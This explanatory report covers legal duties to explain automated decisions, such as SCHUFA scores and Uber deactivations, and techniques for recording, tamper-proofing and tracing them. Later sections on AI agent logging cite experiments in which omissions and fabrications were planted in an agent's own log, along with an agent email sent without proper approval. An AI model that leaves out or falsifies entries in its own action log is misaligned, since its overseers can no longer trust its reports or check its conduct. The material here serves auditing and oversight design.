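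SCHUFA appealed all four cases and won on 21 October 2026. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back for a new hearing, because the Dresden court had never established that the scores had determined any decision. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Federal Court also found two of the claimants' requests too vague. The court questioned whether the right covers the "base score", since SCHUFA calculates it only for consumers themselves.

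The written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. The judges rejected its general claim that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm. Rijo reports that if a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. A particular detail may still deserve protection, but SCHUFA has to justify protecting it.

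The judges also considered the letters SCHUFA sent the four claimants in 2023. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), the letters listed scores, rating levels and probabilities in a table and referred readers to the internet for more. If the Dresden court finds that the right applies, those letters were inadequate. SCHUFA nonetheless said that the judgments confirmed its practice on central points.

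By then SCHUFA had already begun replacing the model. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a new score, introduced in March 2026, uses 12 criteria where the old one used about 250 pieces of data. Each criterion earns points, so people can work out their own total. The old score will remain in use until the end of 2028. The change suggests that a company that must explain a score may find it easier to simplify the calculation than to describe a complicated one.

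The benefits agency could not rely much on trade secrets either. If it had bought its fraud model from a supplier, it could not simply cite the supplier's confidentiality, because the same procedure applies to other companies' secrets.

### When an explanation is not enough

An organisation can explain a decision well and still have had no right to automate it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over how it had deactivated drivers' accounts. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts on suspicion of fraud. Low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority found that no human took part and that drivers lost the ability to earn.

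The case started with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. Uber had already received a €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the new fine at almost 2% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover. The size of the new fine suggests that the regulator regards automating the decision as far more serious than failing to inform drivers.

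Uber has appealed. It called the fine disproportionate and told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

The temporary suspensions closely resemble the benefits agency's hold, because in both cases a program flags suspected fraud and someone's income stops. Having an official approve every hold would not solve the problem. National Law Review advises companies that a routine approval is unlikely to count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs enough information and authority to depart from the system's recommendation. An official who sees only a fraud score lacks that information, so the agency has to explain the score to its own staff before it can explain it to the claimant.

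### Newer rights in Europe

The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official genuinely weighs a score along with other evidence, Article 22 may not apply, even though the score influenced the outcome. Two newer EU laws cover some of these mixed decisions.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive covers any assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that borrowers may request human intervention, receive a clear and comprehensible explanation, give their own view, and have both the assessment and the lending decision reviewed. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. This duty falls on the lender, so borrowers need not go to the credit agency.

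The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026. Member states were supposed to write them into national law a year earlier, but a committee of the German parliament was still reporting on the bill in April 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026).

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers more than credit decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of a system that the Act lists as "high-risk", such as those for recruitment and credit checks. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

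Article 86 would cover at most part of the benefits claimant's case. The Act's list includes AI that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, so the learned fraud model could well be covered. The payment formula would not be, because the Act does not treat a program that only executes rules written by people as AI. Yet it was the formula, working from a duplicate record, that reduced the payment from 480 to 60. A right limited to AI would miss that part of the error, while the GDPR covers automated processing of every kind.

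It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. According to National Law Review, the Act's requirements for the listed high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, later than lawmakers first planned. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, so someone could argue that the right already exists. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and organisations may reply that this category has no effect until December 2027.

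The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automation by letting organisations automate significant decisions on the basis of their own "legitimate interests", which EU law does not permit. Mills & Reeve explain that organisations must in return tell people about the automated decisions and let them contest the result, including through human review. The firm adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain. The UK approach relies more on correcting bad decisions afterwards, so people depend heavily on a notice clear enough to let them object.

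### Reasons and due process in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR right, but older duties apply to particular decisions, whether a person or a program made them.

The most specific legal requirement concerns credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant, normally within 30 days, and either give its reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state its principal reasons specifically. The lender cannot merely cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

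Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that used a scoring system must give reasons that are factors the system actually scored. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

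The American standard is easier to build software for than the European one, but it gives the applicant less information. Someone who reads "length of residence" knows where to look for a mistake, but not what figure the lender had on file or how much a different one would have helped. However, the American applicant doesn't have to prove that a score was decisive before getting an explanation.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued circulars on complex algorithms in 2022 and 2023. It said that a lender cannot use a model whose workings prevent the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and cannot choose the closest reason on a sample form if that was not the real one. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, and in 2025 it withdrew dozens of guidance documents on various subjects, but the duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars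 because it is in the Act and the regulation.

When the government makes the decision, the U.S. Constitution's guarantee of due process applies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients notice of the reasons and a hearing before ending their payments.

Courts have disagreed about what due process requires when a decision is based on a secret score. In the case behind *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The rating came from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker would not disclose how it weighed different factors. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the rating without seeing how it was calculated.

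The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that such scores must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing them must warn judges about their weaknesses, including the secrecy of the method.

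A federal court in Texas was stricter in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district used a private company's software to score teachers on their students' test results, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The company kept the method secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district also told teachers that it would not promptly correct an individual score, because rerunning the analysis would be expensive and could change everyone else's.

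The court allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial because it found that they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. It did not order the company to reveal its method. The court reasoned that if the method deserved protection as a secret, the proper remedy was to stop using the scores for dismissals. The parties then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

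*Houston* is weaker precedent than *Loomis* because a trial court issued it before any trial, while *Loomis* came from a state's highest court. But the reasoning in *Houston* fits the benefits hold better, because the judge in *Loomis* had other reasons for the sentence, while the agency has only the score. Being able to check the inputs, which satisfied the court in *Loomis*, would help the claimant find the duplicate record, but it would not help a claimant whose data was correct and whose score was still wrong.

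### The duties compared

| Duty | Trigger | Required content | Exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A request about a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in concise and plain form | Trade secrets and other people's data, as far as an authority or court allows | Complaint to the regulator, court action, damages |
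| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A borrower's request, where a credit assessment involves automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Assessments with no automated processing of personal data | Human intervention and review of the assessment and decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A request about a harmful decision based on a listed high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Software that is not AI; cases where other EU law already gives the right | Complaint to the authority that supervises the system |
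| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant automated decision | Information about the automated decision | Decisions with meaningful human involvement | Human review and a way to contest |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusal of credit or similar adverse action | The specific principal reasons | No need to say how or why a factor counted | Damages and legal costs |
| US due process | A government decision that takes away liberty, a job or a benefit the law protects | Notice of the reasons and a fair chance to challenge them | Courts differ on secret scores | A hearing, or a court order against the decision or policy |

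## Recording what happened so it can be explained later

The program that cut the claimant's March payment ran without an error. It read two correctly formatted pay records, added them up and applied the formula. An ordinary error log would contain nothing about this run, because programmers write such logs to record crashes, failed connections and malformed data. People who question a decision are usually asking about a run like this one, in which nothing failed.

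Logging more text helps less than one might expect. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted failures in simulated logs of an AI agent, a language model that acts through other software. They then searched for a safety check that had run on one of the agent's actions. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them right. When the log had a separate field for safety checks, the search returned only the right entry. They designed both the failures and the searches, so the difference may be smaller in practice, but whoever designs a log still has to anticipate the questions people will ask.

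### What the record has to hold

Brandes lists ten questions that a record of a decision should answer, such as who or what decided, on what material and under which rule. To justify each one, Brandes removes its answer from an otherwise complete record and asks what a reader can no longer do: explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, work it out again or challenge it. Brandes wrote the questions for decisions that need judgment and considers an event log enough for mechanical ones. The same removal test shows what that log must contain. For the March payment, with invented record numbers and times, it needs these entries:

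| Entry | Contents | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| First pay record, as received | No. P-881, 1,400, from the payroll feed, 28 March, 02:00 | What did the agency receive, and from whom? |
| Second pay record, as received | No. P-881, 1,400, from the payroll feed, 28 March, 02:07 | Why is the recorded income double the real one? |
| Income total | 2,800, the two records it came from, program version | How did the pay records become one income figure? |
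| Payment calculation | Formula version, input 2,800, result 60 | Why 60 rather than 480? |
| Fraud check | Model version, input data, score, cut-off, hold | Why 0 rather than 60? |
| Staff actions | Every edit, override or approval, with a name and time | Did a person change a figure or approve the hold? |
| Outcome | 0 paid, date, text of the letter | What did the agency decide, and what did it tell the claimant? |

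The repeated record number, P-881, shows that the two entries describe the same payment. The matching amounts alone would not show this, because two payments of 1,400 could come from two jobs, and the agency would then be right to count both.

The agency also has to save each pay record as it arrives, before any clean-up. If its database keeps one row per record number, the second copy overwrites the first. The agency then has a single record of 1,400 and an income of 2,800, with nothing to explain the difference. It also needs version numbers for its rules, because the rules change. If the agency raises the income threshold in April, anyone who recalculates March under the April rules will get the wrong answer.

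Including the right fields in a form does not guarantee that anyone will fill them in. Brandes's format accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were all blank, because its automatic check tested only whether the fields existed.

### Connecting the entries

An event log lists events in the order they occurred. This is simple and takes few computing resources, but on a busy night thousands of other people's pay records may separate the two copies of P-881, and an investigator needs to know which entries belong together.

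*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards organisation W3C, provides a common way to describe *provenance*, the documented history of a piece of data. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or an income figure, with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person, organisation or program, bears some responsibility for an activity.

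Links between these types form a graph that an investigator can follow backwards. The 60 came from the payment calculation, which used the income figure of 2,800. That figure came from the adding-up step, which used two deliveries of record P-881. The investigator reaches the duplicate by following a few links, without reading anyone else's entries.

The graph shows what an activity used, but some of those inputs may not have affected the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, the fraud program might read the claimant's address but give it no weight. Finding out which inputs affected the result requires a causal analysis of the record.

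An agency can build the graph without rewriting its programs. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) describes a method in which engineers draw the graph once, as a template with blanks. The running program logs only the values for the blanks, and a separate tool fills in the template when someone needs the full history.

### Running the program again

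*Replay* means running a program again from its record so that it repeats the same steps. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a replay tool that started at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It relies on a processor nearly always doing the same thing when given the same starting point and inputs. The tool therefore records only what reaches the program from outside, such as data from files and the network, and when the operating system interrupted the program. During replay, rr supplies the same data and interruptions at the same points.

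Parts of a program that run at the same time can interfere with each other unpredictably, so rr runs only one at a time. This makes recording slow for programs that do many things at once. Four of the five test programs took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as usual when recorded, but the fifth, which built a large piece of software in parallel, took nearly eight times as long. The compressed recordings grew by 0.08 to 19 megabytes per second, not counting copies of files.

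The agency doesn't need rr for the payment formula. If it has the income, the formula and the version numbers, anyone can repeat the calculation and get 60. Repeating the calculation confirms that the record is complete enough to reproduce the result, but it also reproduces the mistake without showing that 2,800 is wrong. A tool like rr is more useful when nobody knows what the program did, as with the Horizon screen that failed to close at Dalmellington.

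### Recorders in vehicles and robots

Investigators cannot recreate the exact conditions on a street after an incident, so the record for a machine that moves about in the world has to include what its sensors picked up. Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 quantities. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes an equivalent for robots that continuously records sensor data and the robot's internal state.

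*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for recorders on social robots. By default, the recorder saves motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten, and commands whenever they arrive. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel two metres between sensor readings. The field that would help most in explaining why a robot did something is optional. It holds the robot's decision and the reason for it, such as turning left because of an obstacle.

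Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" A separate program that reads a copy of the recorded data would not break it.

Flight and car recorders have limited space, so they overwrite their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours and that a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds. This is often enough after a crash, because everyone knows that something has happened. A benefits claimant may not learn of a decision until a payment fails to arrive, and by then a recorder with so little space could have overwritten the record of it.

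Times in a log can also be wrong. In the draft standard's sample log, the timestamp on a "Run" command is about 11 seconds earlier than the one on the entry before it. It matches the timestamp of an earlier "Halt" command, so this is probably a copying error. The order of the entries reveals the error, which is a good reason to number entries as well as timestamp them.

Each entry in the draft also ends with a checksum, a short number calculated from the entry's contents. It reveals accidental damage, but someone who alters an entry on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match.

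### Making changes detectable

A *tamper-evident* record lets a checker detect any later change to it. The usual method is a hash chain, in which a hash function computes a short fingerprint from each entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it.

A toy rule shows how this works. Add the amount in the entry to the previous fingerprint, multiply by 7 and keep the last three digits:

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
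|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay record P-881 received: 1,400 | 7 × (0 + 1,400) = 9,800 | 800 |
| 2. Pay record P-881 received: 1,400 | 7 × (800 + 1,400) = 15,400 | 400 |
| 3. Payment calculated: 60 | 7 × (400 + 60) = 3,220 | 220 |

Suppose an employee hides the duplicate by changing the amount in entry 2 to 0. Its fingerprint should now be 600, because 7 × (800 + 0) = 5,600, but the log still shows 400. If the employee changes that to 600, entry 3's fingerprint is then wrong, because 7 × (600 + 60) = 4,620 and the log shows 220 instead of 620. The employee can change that to 620 too, but anyone who noted the original final fingerprint of 220 will see the difference.

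The toy rule is easy to defeat. Changing the second amount from 1,400 to 400 leaves every fingerprint the same. Real systems use much stronger functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

The chain still needs someone outside to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, notes that a person with enough access can rewrite the whole chain, and that only an outside copy will reveal it. The last entry is also vulnerable. When Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, the chain alone caught nine of the changes. It missed the change to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Sealing every 100 entries under a joint fingerprint caught all ten.

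They also published the seals on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 entries. This exposed a further trick, in which the operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the fingerprints. The benefits agency could do something simpler, such as sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every night or printing it on claimants' letters.

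The overhead is small. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the full system typically took 48 millionths of a second to record an entry, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to a simple list in memory, but still processed about 44,600 entries per second on one processor core.

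### What a chain cannot show

A hash chain can reveal that an entry was changed after it was logged, but not that it was false when written. The agency's log recorded an income of 2,800, which was wrong from the start, and that entry will still pass verification. People sometimes write false entries deliberately. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

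A chain doesn't reveal missing entries either. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs an example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. Zhao proves that checking such a log on its own cannot establish that it is complete. If whoever keeps the log omits an action, the log looks the same as if the action had never happened.

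Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log still requires trust in the operator if the operator keeps it.

For the benefits agency, the outside check could be the payroll company's list of what it sent and when. If that list shows one dispatch of P-881, the record was duplicated on the way to the agency or after it arrived. If it shows two, the payroll company needs to explain why it sent P-881 twice. For staff actions, the agency needs a component that every edit must pass through. Otherwise, someone could have made an edit that the log doesn't show.

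### Why a language model may not repeat itself

Replay is harder with large language models. They normally pick each word, or part of a word, partly at random. Operators can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely option, but the same question can still produce different answers.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The answer to one person can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When two words are almost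 equally likely, a tiny difference may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that word.

The company asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

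Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26. That delay would be easy to accept for decisions about people's income, though perhaps not for casual chat.

Even with this fix, results can change with different hardware or software versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of graphics processors affect the output. The effect was especially strong in models that write out long chains of reasoning, because an early rounding difference can change everything that follows.

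An organisation should save the model's output, the exact input, the settings and the versions of the model, software and hardware. If inference is repeatable, an auditor can then rerun the request and check that the saved answer came from that model.

### Recording what AI agents do

Records matter even more for an AI agent, which may take thousands of actions that nobody can safely repeat. Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each one:

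- the action the model proposed
- the safety rules applied to it, with their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the information the agent had used
- the versions of the code
- any other agent that had requested the action

Recording the proposal separately from the command lets an investigator see whether something changed between the two. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

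Human approval is easy to record badly. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, a company claims that a person approves every external email. One email goes to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The company's policy requires prior approval naming the recipient and the attachment, but the server that issues those approvals has none for this email. The click shows only that someone using that account confirmed something. Zhao recommends keeping approvals in a component outside the agent's control.

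Zhao also considers lost logs. If the approval server's log for that hour had disappeared, an auditor could not conclude that the email broke the policy. The auditor should find that nobody can tell whether it did, and find separately that the company failed to keep its records.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and, according to Zhao, from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

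Under Articles 19 and 26, as adopted in 2024, both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it must keep the logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months can easily be too short. The Austrian man who asked about his credit score in 2021, for example, wanted to know about a check from 2019.

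Zhao notes that Article 12 of the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular question. The article also does not require that records show whether someone has altered them. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Because the Act does not cover the payment formula, the agency could comply with Article 12 and still lose the entries that reveal the duplicate.

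### How much to keep, and for how long

Saving storage space is a weak reason to keep less information. An agency that logged 20 entries of 512 bytes a month for each of a million claimants would need about 10 gigabytes a month, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Privacy is a much better reason, because the log contains people's pay, their employers and suspicions of fraud. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for research into what a robot's recorder should store, how often and over what period, and how to protect privacy. One technical answer is the system in *aiAuthZ*, which encrypts the contents of entries and erases them after a set period. The chain can still be verified afterwards, because its fingerprints do not depend on the encrypted contents.

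If the agency erased the contents, however, it could no longer prove that P-881 had arrived twice, though it could still prove that it had made a decision in March and what the outcome was. It should keep the contents at least until the claimant's time to contest the decision runs out, and longer if a dispute has started.

Encryption can also limit who can read each entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every entry its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can open only those three. The claimant could receive their own entries in the same way. This protection depends on the operator's cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open everything in it. Fingerprints can also leak information. Someone who knew the rest of an entry could try every plausible income until the fingerprint matched, unless the agency had first added a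 random value to the entry.

Keeping the fraud model secret is easier to reconcile with a full record. The log can identify the model by its version and fingerprint, which reveal nothing about how it works. But rerunning a decision requires the model, so the supplier or an independent holder must keep it for as long as the agency keeps its records of the decisions the model influenced.

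## Working back from the record to the cause

A program may take thousands of small steps between reading one claimant's pay record and printing a letter, and most of them don't affect the amount. Somebody has to pick out the few that do. Programmers have worked on this problem for decades because they need to find bugs, and most methods for answering "why did that happen?" come from their debugging tools.

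### Keeping only the steps that mattered

*Dynamic slicing* works backwards from one output of one run and keeps only the steps that led to it. It follows data dependencies, which connect a step to whatever produced the values it used, and control dependencies, which connect a step to the test that let it run.

Here is a simplified version of the March run, assuming that the fraud model reads the income total and the claimant's address:

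| Step | What the program did | In the slice for the 60? | In the slice for the 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read pay record P-881: 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Read pay record P-881: 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Read the claimant's address | No | Yes |
| 4 | Added up the income: 2,800 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Applied the formula: 60 | Yes | No |
| 6 | Computed a fraud score above the cut-off | No | Yes |
| 7 | Set the payment to 0 | No | Yes |
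| 8 | Printed the letter | No | No |

The slice for the 60 leads back to the duplicate, just as the provenance graph would.

The slice for the 0 leaves out the formula because the program replaced the 60 with 0 without using the 60's value. An engineer who asked only where the 0 came from would find the hold but might never learn that the payment was already wrong.

A slice can also contain too much or too little. Like a provenance graph, it includes anything a step read, so the slice for the 0 contains the address even if the address did not affect the score. A trace contains only steps that ran, so neither slice shows that the program lacks a check for repeated record numbers.

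### Asking about what is on the screen

Slicing tools make the user choose a variable in the code, so the user must already suspect where the trouble is. But Ko and Myers report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* that developers' initial guesses in their studies were wrong almost 90% of the time. Their tool, the Whyline, instead lets people point at something the program displayed and choose a question about it from a menu.

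The first version worked in Alice, a programming environment for making interactive 3D worlds. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) describes a user who was building a Pac-Man game and expected Pac to shrink when a ghost touched him. When he didn't, she chose "why didn't Pac resize .5?" from the menu, and the tool showed the test that had blocked the resizing. Pac had already eaten the big dot, so the ghost was no longer chasing him. The program was working as she had written it, and without the tool she might have searched for a bug that did not exist.

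A later version handles ordinary Java programs. It records a run, and the user then moves a slider to the moment of interest and clicks on, say, a line of the wrong colour. The tool builds "why did" questions from the line's properties and the parts of the program that affected it. To keep the menu short, it leaves out code that the user has neither written nor referred to.

The tool answers a "why did" question by computing a backward slice and showing it one step at a time, with follow-up questions about the values each step used. In one painting program, this led from a black line to the colour the program had used, and then to an instruction that read the green slider instead of the blue one.

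A "why didn't" question is harder because there is no event to trace back from. The tool looks for the instructions that could have produced the missing output and works out why each one did not run. The program may never have called that code, an error may have stopped it early, or a condition may have led the program down a different branch. If the instruction did run, the tool shows this, and the user learns that the question was based on a mistake. If the output appeared with the wrong value, the tool finds where the value's actual path diverged from the expected one.

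The Java version does not support questions like the claimant's, "Why wasn't the payment 480?", which ask why a continuous quantity did not have one exact value. Answering them can take a lot of computing and produce too many possible reasons. The benefits agency has an easier problem, because its formula is one line long and anyone can see which income would have produced 480.

### How well the Whyline worked

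The 2004 test compared five people who built a Pac-Man game with the Whyline and four who had built one without it in an earlier study. In six debugging situations that came up in both studies, the people with the Whyline found the error 7.8 times faster on average. They also completed 3.2 of the game's six requirements in 90 minutes, compared with 2.25 for those without it. The groups were very small and came from separate studies, and Ko and Myers improved the tool between sessions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

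*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, by Ko and Myers, describes a better test of the Java version. Twenty master's students in software engineering had 30 minutes to investigate each of two real bug reports from a 150,000-line program. Half had the Whyline, and half had an ordinary debugger inside the same interface.

| Task | Succeeded with the Whyline | Succeeded with the ordinary debugger |
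|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that did nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Find out why a list omitted a second item with the same name | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the checkbox task, the Whyline group was also about twice as fast. On the harder task, most people failed even with the tool. Participants asked few "why didn't" questions, some of which took up to a minute to answer. Neither group could edit the program to test ideas about a bug, as programmers commonly do, so the ordinary debugger may have looked worse than it is.

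A smaller comparison is more encouraging for non-specialists. Nine people, most of whom described themselves as novices, used the Whyline to find the slider bug in a median of 4 minutes, compared with 10 for eighteen self-described experts using other tools. Within the Whyline group, novices tended to be faster than skilled developers. The novices asked "Why is the line black?" and followed the answer, while the skilled developers formed theories and then looked for questions to test them. But these novices could still read code, and they needed to in order to use the tool's answers.

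The main practical limit is recording, which made interactive programs 2 to 8 times slower and programs such as compilers 10 to 20 times slower. Ko and Myers consider recordings of more than a few minutes impractical. An agency could not record an entire night's payments this way, but it could save the inputs, which any good record should include, and rerun one claimant's calculation with the recorder on when that person asks.

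The Whyline also has no information about what the program was supposed to do. It can show that the formula used 2,800 and that 2,800 came from two pay records, but a person has to decide whether anything was wrong with that.

### Answers for people who do not program

Word processors often do things their users didn't ask for, such as changing "teh" to "the". In *Answering Why and Why Not Questions in User Interfaces* (2006), Myers, Weitzman and colleagues described Crystal, a framework for building programs that can explain such behaviour to ordinary users. They used it to build a demonstration text editor modelled on Microsoft Word.

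A user can open a "why" menu of recent events or press a key while pointing at a word or a blank space. The editor shows an answer of a sentence or two, opens the relevant dialog box, and highlights the setting responsible. A person who asks why "Teh" became "The" sees the checkbox that controls automatic correction and can turn it off at once. The menu also covers some things that did not happen, such as a copy command that had no effect because the user had selected nothing.

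In Crystal, each command stores the settings it depended on and the button or menu item that triggered it. The framework follows these links backwards, so it doesn't need to trace every instruction. The programmers still had to decide which events users could ask about, and they left out ordinary typing because nobody needs to ask why pressing B produced a "b". The explanations added about 10% to the editor's code.

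Twenty people with little or no experience of Word each tried six tasks, ten of them with the "why" features. Those ten completed an average of 5.6 tasks, compared with 4.2 for the people without the features. They also took less time per completed task, 91 seconds against 138, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Myers and colleagues assume that everything the editor does is intended, and say that Crystal is not meant to explain bugs. Its method could still help people find them. If the payment program in the benefits case stored its dependencies as Crystal does, it could show the claimant that it had used an income of 2,800 from two pay records, both numbered P-881. That answer would be accurate even if the program never flagged the duplicate as a fault, and the claimant would spot the problem immediately.

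### Finding a cause by experiment

To find out which steps in a slice made a difference, an investigator can change something and run the program again.

Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, automates the search for a failure's cause with a method called *delta debugging*. It needs one failing run, one working run and an automatic test that distinguishes them. The method repeatedly applies part of the difference between the two runs and checks whether the failure appears, until it can narrow the difference no further.

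Zeller's main example is a short program that crashed the GNU C compiler, the software that translates it into machine instructions. An empty file compiled without trouble, so something in the program caused the crash. Adding the program's opening lines to the empty file didn't cause a crash, but adding its loop did. After 21 tests, which took about two seconds, the method isolated the characters "+1.0", and removing them stopped the crash.

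The number of tests depends on how many give a clear result. If every test clearly passes or fails, each one can halve the number of remaining candidates, so 1,000 candidates need about 10 tests. But some tests are inconclusive. Removing only the "+" left a program that was not valid C, and the error message gave no information about the crash. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of candidates, though Zeller says this does not occur in practice.

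The same procedure works on the values inside a running program. Zeller pauses both runs at the same point, copies some values from the failing run into the working one, and lets the working run continue. Repeating this at several points gives a chain of causes. The "+1.0" created an addition in the compiler's internal version of the program, the addition led to a loop in a structure that should have had none, and the loop crashed the compiler.

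In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) applied delta debugging to user actions as well as typed input. In their case study, they examined a crash of the Mozilla browser after 95 user actions to find which of those actions were needed to cause it.

The benefits agency could start from a month when the payment was correct. Suppose the claimant got 480 in February and 0 in March, and four things had changed in between: a new address, new bank details, a program update and a second copy of the pay record. The agency takes the February data, applies the new address and bank details, and gets 480. It adds the program update and still gets 480. When it adds the last change, the second copy of the pay record, it gets 0. The agency would run these tests on a separate copy of the system so that they don't trigger real payments.

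### When either cause would have been enough

Zeller defines a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. Lawyers call this a *but-for cause*. Software suits this test unusually well because the agency can rerun March with one pay record, whereas nobody can rerun a car crash with a different driver. If the fraud score then stays below the cut-off, there is no hold and the payment is 480.

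Without the duplicate record, therefore, none of the 480 would have been lost. The record caused 420 of the loss through the formula, which produced 60 instead of 480, and the remaining 60 through the hold.

The test runs into trouble one step further along. The agency can change the income figure that the formula uses, or the hold, or both:

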